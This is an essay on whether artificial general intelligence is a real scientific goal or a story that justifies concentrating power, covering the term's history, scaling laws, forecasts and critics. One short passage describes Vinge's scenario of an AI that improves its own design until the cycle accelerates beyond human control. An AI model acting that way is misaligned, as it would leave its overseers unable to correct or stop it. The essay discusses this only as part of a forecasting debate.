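# Is Artificial General Intelligence a Scientific Breakthrough or a Story That Justifies Concentrating Power?

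## What "AGI" means and how it became the industry's goal

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of mental work that people can do. People dispute the exact definition and whether any existing system meets it. Several of the largest AI companies say they are trying to build AGI, and some people in the industry think it has already arrived. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said so on a podcast in March 2026, where the test was whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of a billion dollars. Kahn noted in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI’* (2026) that few AI researchers accept that test. Other people regard AGI as a vague idea whose main effect is to bring money and political favour to a few companies and governments.

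Most AI built so far is narrow AI, meaning it is made for one kind of task. AlphaGo, the program Google DeepMind first used to beat a world champion at Go, could only play Go. AGI has no undisputed example, but a hypothetical one would be a single system that could keep a company's books and then, without being rebuilt, learn to plan a hospital's staffing about as well as a competent person would. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work, for instance a machine that could outdo the world's physicists at physics and its lawyers at law.

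Most researchers treat AGI and superintelligence as separate milestones, but writers outside the field often merge them. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the Marine Corps University's website, treats the two terms as synonyms in one sentence. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, comes close to doing the same in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, which describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Anyone who comes across "AGI" in a speech or newspaper has to work out which of the two it means.

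### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, prepared it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He argued that self-replicating factories, or any military production system fully automated by AI, would make a confrontation between equal powers unstable, because whoever began to rearm first might win. He defined AGI as systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take over from a thinking person at almost any point in "industrial or military operations". Such systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace one in tasks such as running a mine or planning a battle.

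Gubrud cared about machines replacing people because people had always limited arms races. They tire, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars. A fully automated war machine could be "ordered into action without delay or resistance". At home, Gubrud feared "feudal concentrations of wealth in the hands of technoindustrialists". Worry about AGI concentrating power is therefore as old as the term, though Gubrud worried about the machines rather than how people talked about them.

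Few people read the paper, and the term caught on only after others coined it again independently. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful AI, with the working title "Real AI". In a Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel recalled that he thought this too edgy, since narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. Peter Voss, another AI developer, remembers the naming differently. He told Intel in an interview that he, Goertzel and Legg had settled on the title together.

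In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel gave two reasons for not using the existing phrase "strong AI". It implied that everyone else's AI was weak, which seemed rude to the makers of a chess champion like Deep Blue. It also already had a meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel was never very fond of the term "AGI". He conceded that no real intelligence is fully general and that nobody has a totally clear idea what "intelligence" means.

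The book *Artificial General Intelligence* came out in hardcover on 30 November 2006, with a 2007 copyright date. Its opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel's "Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence", contrasts AGI with narrow AI, such as programs for chess or medical diagnosis. It defines AGI as software that can solve a variety of complex problems in different domains and that controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". This is much more like a mind than Gubrud's replacement worker. Pennachin and Goertzel admitted that work on AGI had "a bit of a bad reputation", as if its practitioners were trying to build a perpetual motion machine. They replied that although physics forbids perpetual motion, no known science forbids AGI, which they called "merely an engineering problem", though a very hard one.

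### DeepMind, OpenAI and the charter

Legg took the idea into business when he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg's *From academia to industry* gives the founding date as 2010 and the purpose as creating "artificial agents with general intelligence", though the company's home page, after Google had bought it, gave 2011. According to Kahn, Legg put the phrase "artificial general intelligence" on the front page of the first business plan. The term was still awkward to say aloud. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes Hassabis at a conference near San Francisco in August 2010, announcing a talk on approaches to building something and stalling before he said "AGI". The public saw less of the term. DeepMind's *Who We Are* page, from the company's first years inside Google, gave the mission as "Solve Intelligence" and the product as "general-purpose learning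 algorithms".

Secondary accounts sometimes get OpenAI's early history wrong. Kahn writes that its founding principles in 2015 included the aim of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". But the launch statement that OpenAI (2015) published on 11 December of that year has no such line and never mentions AGI. OpenAI wrote instead of advancing "digital intelligence", and said that the benefits and dangers of "human-level AI" were equally hard to fathom.

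The aim appears in the charter that OpenAI adopted in 2018. The charter is undated, but The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported it as new on 10 April. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that needs a person at every step. "Outperform" requires more than matching humans, and "most" allows for failures in a minority of jobs. Because the definition is limited to "economically valuable work", a system could qualify without anything resembling thoughts or worries, and brilliant conversation would not be enough if nobody could employ the system.

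Kahn argues that the charter replaced a cognitive measure of AGI with a financial one. That seems right when the charter is compared with Goertzel and Pennachin, but it resembles Gubrud's earlier definition, which was also based on the human labour AGI could replace. The similarity is easy to miss because Kahn omits the words "industrial or military" when quoting Gubrud.

In the charter, OpenAI also promised to avoid uses of AI or AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. It said it expected to need substantial resources. The short document therefore combined the ambition to build AGI, the need for money and the concern about power four years before most people had heard of the company.

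OpenAI took much longer to use the term in its tax filings. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) goes through the mission statements in these annual filings, which the US tax authority can use to judge whether a nonprofit deserves its exemption. OpenAI wrote "digital intelligence" until 2021, when it changed the phrase to "general-purpose artificial intelligence". "Artificial general intelligence" first appeared in the filing for 2024, which OpenAI released in November 2025, as Gioino reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026).

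### After ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 spread the term beyond this small circle. In March 2023 *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper by a team at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, argued that OpenAI's model GPT-4 was an early and incomplete version of AGI. Critics accused the team of hype, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "still flawed, still limited". In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", but at about the same time he told an interviewer that AGI had become "a very sloppy term". By then, OpenAI and Microsoft had written the term into their contract.

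Government and its advisers also adopted the term. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), which came out of the policy institute's standing Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, applies it to international security, the subject for which Gubrud coined it. *agi (disambiguation)*, a newsletter essay, traces the whole vocabulary of the AI debate to about fifty people in a Bay Area subculture. It also notes that the leading laboratories have all named AGI as their goal and that there is little agreement on what AGI is.

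OpenAI has recently used the term "AGI" less often. Its charter used it twelve times, but *Our principles*, a longer statement by Altman from April 2026, uses it twice and gives much more space to who will hold power. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), an article on the German news site heise online, summed up the change as less about AGI and more about power.

### The reality claim and the power claim

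People on both sides tend to treat two claims as one. The reality claim is that AGI is a coherent technical goal that people can reach or have already reached. The power claim is that talk of AGI helps a few companies or governments gain money, control or exemption from rules. Because the power claim is about talk, someone could share Gubrud's fear of how the machines would affect the distribution of wealth and still think that talking about AGI is harmless, or even a useful warning.

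Whether AGI is a scientific breakthrough and whether it is a story that justifies concentrating power are separate questions. Drug companies profit from promoting medicines that work, so a firm's gain from using the word "AGI" is poor evidence that the term has no substance. Likewise, a very capable model does not show that its maker's appeals to AGI are innocent. When Pennachin and Goertzel were writing, an AI researcher could dismiss AGI as a perpetual motion machine without supposing that anyone was gaining power by promoting it, because talk of AGI brought its promoters mostly embarrassment.

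The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, denies the reality claim and affirms the power claim. In 2025 it described AGI as a mythology that keeps investment flowing and gives governments an excuse to leave present-day systems alone. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) is an academic version of this argument. The table below puts Altman in the opposite corner. In *Our principles* he treats AGI as achievable and says that OpenAI will resist the technology's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". His placement is an inference, because he does not discuss talk of AGI as such, and he has an obvious interest in the answer. He attributes his company's habit of "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" to its belief in universal prosperity, but a critic would cite the same purchases as evidence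 for the power claim.

Kahn leans towards accepting both. He treats AGI as something that a good enough yardstick could measure and that current models had not reached by March 2026, but he also calls it a marketing slogan when companies use it. No prominent figure today holds the remaining combination. The closest are computer scientists who avoid the word only because they think it is undefined and unmeasurable, and who draw no conclusion about power.

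| | Talk of AGI serves the powerful | Talk of AGI does not especially serve the powerful |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI is real or reachable** | Kahn (leaning) | Altman |
| **AGI is neither** | AI Now Institute | No prominent holder now; some AI researchers around 2007 |

The claims affect each other when the question is whether concentrating power is justified. If AGI is close, a government might defend giving unusual resources to the companies building it, or it might decide to restrain them now. That defence fails if the concept of AGI is confused, regardless of what the companies sincerely believe.

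### What "breakthrough" could mean

People who call AGI a breakthrough may have in mind a single discovery, with a date and an author, of the mechanism that makes general intelligence possible. The novelist Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), comes close to this view when he says that the mechanism and scale of language-model training "did something new". The AI Now Institute disagrees. It compares the present boom with a failed American computing programme of the 1980s and argues that the advances in both cases came from more computing power and data, not revolutionary science. This objection has some force, although finding out that scale works so well might itself count as a discovery.

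A breakthrough could also be the crossing of a threshold, however many small steps led up to it. OpenAI's charter describes AGI this way, referring to a time "before AGI" and to "late-stage AGI development". On this view, whether a breakthrough has happened depends on where the line is and who judges that a system has crossed it. Huang's announcement is an example. The podcaster set the line at a company worth a billion dollars, and Huang declared it crossed, adding that nobody had said the company must stay worth that much. He also put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building another Nvidia at zero.

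The breakthrough may instead be a gradual accumulation that people name afterwards. OpenAI's founders expected something like this in 2015, when they wrote of "whittling away" at the constraints on AI until, in the extreme case, it reached human performance on virtually every intellectual task. In a 2024 interview cited in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Altman said he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time". Although Sloan talks of something new, he thinks that AGI is here and that nobody will ever know when it arrived.

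If AGI comes that way, no experiment will settle when it arrived, because the date depends on when people agree to use the word. What the systems can do at any given time is still a question of fact. Belsunces Gonçalves sees a danger in the lack of a fixed date, because it makes a promise nearly impossible to check and can let it attract investment for a very long time. But lacking a date doesn't make AGI unreal, since electrification was real and had no single day of arrival either.

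## The case that AGI is a real and reachable technical goal

Someone can believe in AGI without being able to name the day on which it arrived or will arrive. The case for it usually rests on four premises:

1. Human brains are physical systems and have general intelligence, so general intelligence is physically possible.
2. AI systems have improved predictably as developers have given them more computing power and data.
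3. One trained system now handles many unrelated tasks.
4. AI increasingly speeds up research on AI.

The premise about brains establishes only that AGI is possible. Believers offer the other three as reasons, short of deductive proof, to think that people can build it with roughly the methods they have now. Not every believer needs all four. Those who think AGI has already arrived rely mainly on the breadth of today's models, so their case would hold even if progress stopped. Those who think it is a few years away have to extrapolate, so they depend much more on scaling and on AI's help with research.

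### Brains and scaling

A brain is made of ordinary matter and can learn to keep a company's books or plan a hospital's staffing, so some arrangement of matter can do these things. Extending this argument to computers requires the further premise that the brain's intelligence comes from how it processes information and not from its being alive. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, defends that premise in the book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). The Poggio Lab at MIT, introducing an interview about the book, describes its thesis as the view that intelligence is "substrate-independent prediction", found in the earliest self-replicating molecules as well as in modern AI.

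Even some firm opponents of AGI accept that a computer could in principle think. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that human thought may be a form of computation, but deny that anyone can reproduce it in practice. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread". That seems a fair limit on the argument from the brain, which doesn't show how to build a thinking machine or what one would cost.

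Scaling is what makes the practical claim plausible. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs of different sizes, that relates a model's error to the resources that went into it. For a language model, the error (or "loss") measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen. A well-known version, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, has this form:

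L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the training runs. E is the error that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues put α at about 0.34, so ten times as many parameters cut the A/N^α part of the error by a little more than half. Cutting it by the same proportion again takes another tenfold increase. These diminishing returns follow a smooth curve, so a developer can fit the curve on small, cheap models and estimate the loss of a huge one before paying to train it.

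However, the formula predicts only loss, and the link between loss and useful abilities is looser. Abilities can even seem to appear suddenly as models grow, which would make them hard to forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023) attributes some of this apparent suddenness to how researchers score tests. Suppose a test consists of sums with five-digit answers and gives no partial credit. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get about 3 percent of the answers right, while one that gets each digit right nine times out of ten will get 59 percent. Partial credit would have shown steady improvement. This supports the argument from scaling, but it doesn't establish what level of loss would be low enough for AGI.

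Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, is also only one source of recent progress. In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, who writes a newsletter about AGI, forecast that four sources would keep producing progress through 2028: pretraining; reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers; more computing time for each answer; and software that lets a model act as an agent. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that all four were still producing progress in October 2026 and that the numerical forecasts from 2025 had been too low. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, had underestimated progress even more, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Eighteen months of good forecasts can't establish that the trend will reach AGI, but they count against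 the idea that believers have merely been extrapolating from hype.

### The view that AGI is already here

Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a former research director at Google, compared the language models of 2023 with ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but its users could program it with loops and conditional instructions, which gave it a generality that earlier calculating machines lacked. Later computers were much better but no more general. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect people to look back on ChatGPT and its early rivals as machines that made up citations and got simple sums wrong but were already general.

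That property is the ability to take on tasks that the designers never envisioned. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments, and did nothing else. A system trained on several such tasks is still narrow, because engineers chose every task in advance. With a large language model, a user can describe a new task in the prompt, perhaps with a few examples, and the model will attempt it. They give the example of asking for "equiantonyms", pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "love" and "hate". They also cite the models' range of topics and languages, and their ability to work with images and sound as well as text.

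Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concluded that these models could perform competently at almost any information task that humans can do, provided that the task can be posed in ordinary language and the result measured. That condition excludes a lot of work, such as calming a frightened patient or deciding which of a firm's projects to abandon, for which nobody has an agreed score. The ENIAC comparison is also weaker than it looks, because computer science has an exact definition of a general-purpose computer, while general intelligence has no equally settled definition. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves prefer a scorecard with many dimensions to a yes-or-no test.

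Most commentators refused to call the models AGI, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought that some had good reasons to distrust the tests. A person who passes a law exam can usually do related legal work, but a model tuned to the exam may not be able to. Other critics, such as the linguist Noam Chomsky and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, held that neural networks lack something essential to reasoning. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig replied that if this means such networks won't work, a well-made test can settle the matter. They rejected the requirement that a system have a certain design to count as intelligent, whatever it can do. They also rejected consciousness as a requirement, because no theory of it would change how well a model does a task. Marcus (2023) disagreed in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, describing their article as the latest of many breathless predictions.

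They suspected that economic fear explained some of the remaining resistance. In their view, people worried about who would gain and lose from AI had ended up denying that it was intelligent, when they should have asked "Who benefits?" directly. This is a useful version of the distinction between the reality claim and the power claim, made from the believers' side. It is weaker as a diagnosis of the critics, because a guess about a sceptic's fears is no better as evidence than a sceptic's guess about a Google vice president's motives.

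### The argument in *Nature*

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks presented a more careful version of the case in a Comment article in *Nature* in February 2026. Between them they work on philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and remove requirements that humans don't meet. As Johnson explains in an account for the University of California San Diego, they don't require perfection, because human experts make mistakes, or mastery of every field, because no person has it. They also don't require a system to work like a brain or outperform people.

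People judge one another's understanding by conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside each other's heads, and no single test decides the matter. Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way, and they arrange the evidence of general intelligence in tiers. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The top tier, which they call superhuman, requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

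They judged that the leading models had already reached the expert tier. They do not require the superhuman tier, since hardly any human reaches it. That tier now looks less remote than when they wrote, as VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported in November that AI systems had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture. Chen states the conclusion conditionally: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too." A critic can reply that humans also lack general intelligence, a view that the article calls coherent but sets aside. Otherwise the critic needs to find an ability that matters for intelligence and that ordinary people have but the models lack.

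Critics have proposed several candidates, and Chen and colleagues usually answer with a person or an imaginary being that lacks the ability in question and still seems intelligent:

- Language models have no bodies, but people would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to them only by radio. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.
- They do not set their own goals. Neither would an oracle that answered every question correctly but only when someone asked.
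- They need far more examples than a child does. But a chess master who took ten years to learn the game is as good as an equally strong player who took one.
- They state falsehoods with confidence, and so do people with false memories.

The article also responds to the charge that models lack an inner picture of the world, arguing that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. It also answers the charge that models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text and so must fail on truly new problems. This charge can be tested, and success on new problems counts against it. However, Bergen concedes that nobody can explain in detail how the models' abilities emerged.

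In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Will Conner objected that Hawking had a body and pursued goals, unlike a brain in a vat. This points to a general weakness in arguing by example. Each example lacks one ability but has most of the others, whereas a language model may lack several at once. A mind may not be able to do without all of these abilities, even though a person can do without any one of them.

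Daniel Story noticed that the article defines general intelligence by what humans can do and later dismisses the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. If some human cognitive tasks involve controlling movement, a disembodied alien could be very intelligent and still fail the definition. His objection to the wording seems right to me, but the article could meet it by limiting its claim to tasks that do not need a body.

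The philosopher Tim Maudlin went further and rejected the inference from behaviour to intelligence. In principle, a gigantic look-up table with a stored reply for every possible input could hold a perfect conversation without being intelligent at all. Maudlin thinks people rightly take one another's behaviour as a sign of intelligence because they know it comes from a similar source, and they know that a computer's behaviour does not. The look-up table does show that a machine could perform well without being intelligent, but the objection bears more on whether to call a machine intelligent than on whether one could do the full range of human mental work. Such a machine would be a technical achievement even if Maudlin were right about it, and its effects on employment or military planning would be much the same.

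### The view that AGI is near

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, place AGI in the near future, and a large part of their disagreement with Chen and colleagues is about what a system must be able to do to count as AGI. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed test, described in Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. Almost nobody could pass this test, which compares a machine with the best that any human mind has done, whereas Chen and colleagues compare it with an individual person.

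In October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, which would mean 2028 or 2029. According to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, he had said in April that AGI was very likely within five years, and in June gave a range of three to five years.

DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg sees a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, The Decoder reports. He defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, which would cover everything human minds can do, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years after minimal AGI.

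IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* traces Legg's forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 to a 2011 blog post, written years before ChatGPT. Legg had already co-founded an AI company, so he wasn't disinterested, but he can't have chosen the date to suit the present boom. His full AGI sounds much like what Hassabis calls AGI. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, Legg's interval of three to six years would put full AGI between late 2030 and late 2033, some years after Hassabis's window. Both founders think an important advance is close, but they may disagree about when full AGI will follow.

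Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of AGI forecasts, cites a panel of experts and superforecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026. The panel's median date was 2050, under a demanding definition that required AI to beat the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. That definition must explain some of the gap between this forecast and the shorter ones. The panel may also have shown the kind of caution that Todd found had hurt superforecasters' accuracy, though a poor record over 18 months is weak evidence about a 24-year forecast.

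The shorter forecasts look more reasonable if AI can speed up its own development. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes the extreme version, which it associates with a 1983 essay by the writer Vernor Vinge. People design an AI that can improve its own design, the improved system makes a better one, and the cycle accelerates beyond human control. Hassabis's forecast doesn't require such a runaway cycle. If AI tools let researchers do four years' work in two, AGI could arrive sooner even with people directing every step.

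### A proof that learning human-like intelligence is intractable

Van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved mathematically that nobody can build AGI by the method the industry is using. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who tries to create a human-like AI from examples that each pair a situation with something a human might do in it. Dr Ingenia works under better conditions than any real company. The data contain no errors, the engineer can use any learning method, even one not yet invented, and a suitable program of limited size certainly exists, so the only problem is to find it.

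The standard of success is also very low. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of human-like behaviours in situation s. A program that chose at random would pick a human-like behaviour with probability |B_s|/|B|. Dr Ingenia needs a program A that does slightly better:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here n is the length of the situation's description. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, the program only has to beat 5 percent by this margin. The learning method only needs a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

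The paper's "Ingenia Theorem" states that this task is intractable, meaning that no method can perform it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Like most such results, the theorem depends on an unproved assumption that nearly all computer scientists accept, one closely related to the conjecture that P does not equal NP.

The proof works by contradiction and uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives sample inputs, each with an answer of 0 or 1, and is promised that either some efficient program of limited size predicts every answer or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved that finding out which is true is intractable. Now suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could feed it the puzzle's samples as if they recorded human behaviour,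 run it several times, and test the resulting programs on fresh samples. A perfect program would have to exist if the best of them clearly beat a coin toss, and almost certainly would not exist if none did. The method would therefore solve quickly a puzzle that has no fast solution, so it cannot exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in van Rooij and colleagues' proof in the step where the solver treats the puzzle's samples as human behaviour. When they introduce the problem, the examples come from people, but the proof allows examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including sources that don't resemble a human at all. Human behaviour is highly structured. A person's chess moves, for instance, nearly always follow the rules. So a method could learn successfully from people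 and still fail on the puzzle.

Guerzhoy shows that the argument, if it worked, would also rule out learning to recognise the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, because the mathematics stays the same when that task replaces AGI. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from light ones. But neural networks learned to classify the ImageNet photographs in 2012, because their design suited natural images, an advantage that researchers call an inductive bias. The theorem does not show whether a suitable bias exists for human behaviour.

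Van Rooij and colleagues present their idealised conditions as making the engineer's task easier than it really is, so the real task must be at least as hard. Guerzhoy's reply also undermines this argument, because a requirement to learn from any source at all makes the task harder. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that AGI is feasible, and someone might still repair the proof, perhaps by arguing that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads. That would be difficult, given how little people can hold in working memory. As it stands, the theorem restates what computer scientists have known since the 1980s, that some simple functions are impossible to learn efficiently from examples.

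On the other side, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig carelessly wrote that a neural network can learn to approximate any computable function from examples of its inputs and outputs. A network that approximates the function may well exist, but the older result shows that finding it can take far too long.

Even a repaired theorem would only concern machines that behave as humans do, while AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it only has to do the work. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without choosing its moves the way a human does. Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger point about cognitive science, which aims to understand people, because a system that gets the same results in a nonhuman way could mislead researchers.

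### Whether expecting AGI soon is "baseless"

In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) say that nobody has a good reason to expect AGI soon, though they do not claim it is impossible. They also worry that the race to build it will add to emissions when the world needs to cut them. They criticize a recent paper by Alan Chan and others, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to their summary, Chan and colleagues observe that AI research is already highly automated, predict that it will be fully automated by 2028, and expect a rapid acceleration towards superhuman AI to follow.

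Hattiangadi and colleagues answer that progress depends on many things, including hardware, data and the design of training environments, any of which could become a bottleneck. AGI may also need a discovery in cognitive science that nobody has made. They add that no one knows how to build AGI, because anyone who did would have built it already. Believers are therefore counting on AI systems to work it out for themselves, but it is unclear why machines would know how to surpass human intelligence if the people who build them do not.

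The roadmap argument is the weakest part of this. Engineers often succeed before they understand why, and Bergen says this happened with language models. Machines are also not limited to what their makers know. Nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis until AI systems helped to do it, although VentureBeat notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

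Hattiangadi and colleagues also make a jump in their reasoning. They first say that possible bottlenecks make the arrival of AGI "highly uncertain", but they end by saying that any rational estimate of the risk of an AGI catastrophe should be vanishingly slim because the expectation of AGI is pure speculation. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive does not make an early arrival very unlikely.

The point about bottlenecks is stronger. If writing code takes half the time in a research project, an AI that made coding instantaneous would only double the project's speed. Chan and colleagues predict the automation of all AI research, which would remove more of the delay, but even an automated researcher has to wait for chips and for experiments to finish. In April 2026, Hassabis called computing power the biggest bottleneck, 澎湃新闻 reported. Such bottlenecks are a good reason to allow for dates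 well after 2029, but they don't affect the argument of Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, which is about models that already exist.

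## The case that AGI is a story that justifies concentrating power

Critics who hold this view say the promise of AGI already has effects, whatever becomes of the technology. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that the fundamental question is who gains when people believe AGI is coming, and calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Hanna and the linguist Bender (2025) describe AGI as a vague name for something that will somehow bring endless abundance. They think it also lets technology executives escape accountability while collecting billions in private capital and public spending. They advise anyone who hears about the promise or threat of AGI to ask which social problems the speaker wants to paper over.

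The AI Now Institute makes the broadest version of the charge. Its report *Artificial Power* (2025) calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because AGI's promoters put it ahead of every other goal and every other way of solving a problem.

Some of these critics deny the reality claim more strongly than others. Hanna and Bender say that AGI doesn't refer to any particular imminent technology, and their book *The AI Con*, as quoted by Voices of VR, calls even "AI" a marketing term. *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025), an MIT Technology Review article, describes a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything as a dream "unmoored from reality" and finds parallels with conspiracy thinking. The comparison fits believers who keep their faith each time a predicted date passes. It fits the industry less well, because conspiracy theories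 usually explain events by a secret plot, while AI companies announce their plans and sell systems that anyone can try.

O'Sullivan argues that the distribution of technological power is a political choice whether or not AGI arrives. Proof that AGI is possible would therefore refute Heaven's argument but not most of O'Sullivan's.

### From a vague promise to concentrated power

These critics describe a process that begins with a goal nobody has clearly defined. Hanna and Bender point out that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI. Yet the benefits sound limitless. In January 2025, the Japanese investor Masayoshi Son joined President Trump to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure, and said that AGI was coming "very, very soon". Son said superintelligence would follow and solve problems that people had never imagined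 they could solve.

AI Now observes that earlier sellers of technical fixes at least had to show how their products would solve the problem. Predictive policing, discussed in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025), is an example. Its makers offered to forecast where crimes would happen, so anyone with the records could compare the forecasts with the crimes. In some cases, fewer than one in a hundred forecasts were right. Nobody can run that check on the promise that AGI will solve unspecified problems at an unspecified time.

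A limitless benefit makes present costs look small. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has dismissed concern about the climate costs of AI on the ground that people aren't organised to solve climate change anyway. He would rather build the data centres and bet on AGI to solve it. The critics don't write this reasoning out as a formula, but it amounts to approving a project whenever

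p × B > C

Here C is the project's cost to society, B is the benefit that AGI would bring, and p is how much the project raises the chance of getting that benefit. If AGI would be worth $100 trillion, a data centre that does $10 billion of damage breaks even if it raises the chance of AGI by one in ten thousand. If B is unlimited, any increase in that chance, however small, outweighs any amount of damage.

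In *Empire of AI* (2025), a book about OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao likens the leading AI companies to colonial empires, which took resources and labour from other people and justified it as a mission to civilise them. The AI companies take writers' and artists' work as training data and rely on poorly paid workers abroad to label it, while promising that AGI will benefit all of humanity. The comparison is useful because an empire's officials could sincerely believe in their mission, so the AGI story can justify taking things without anyone having to lie. But it is limited because the companies have no armies or colonial governments to force people to comply.

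The formula can justify restricting the companies as well as leaving them free. A regulator who thinks a safety rule would raise the chance of a good outcome by one in ten thousand could use the same sum to justify imposing enormous costs on them. Anyone who uses the huge benefit to argue for leaving the companies free must therefore also argue that slowing down is pointless. The critics say that talk of inevitability supplies this second argument: if one company doesn't build AGI, another will, and if American companies don't, Chinese ones will. O'Sullivan says that in such a race "speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness", which leaves no time for the public to deliberate.

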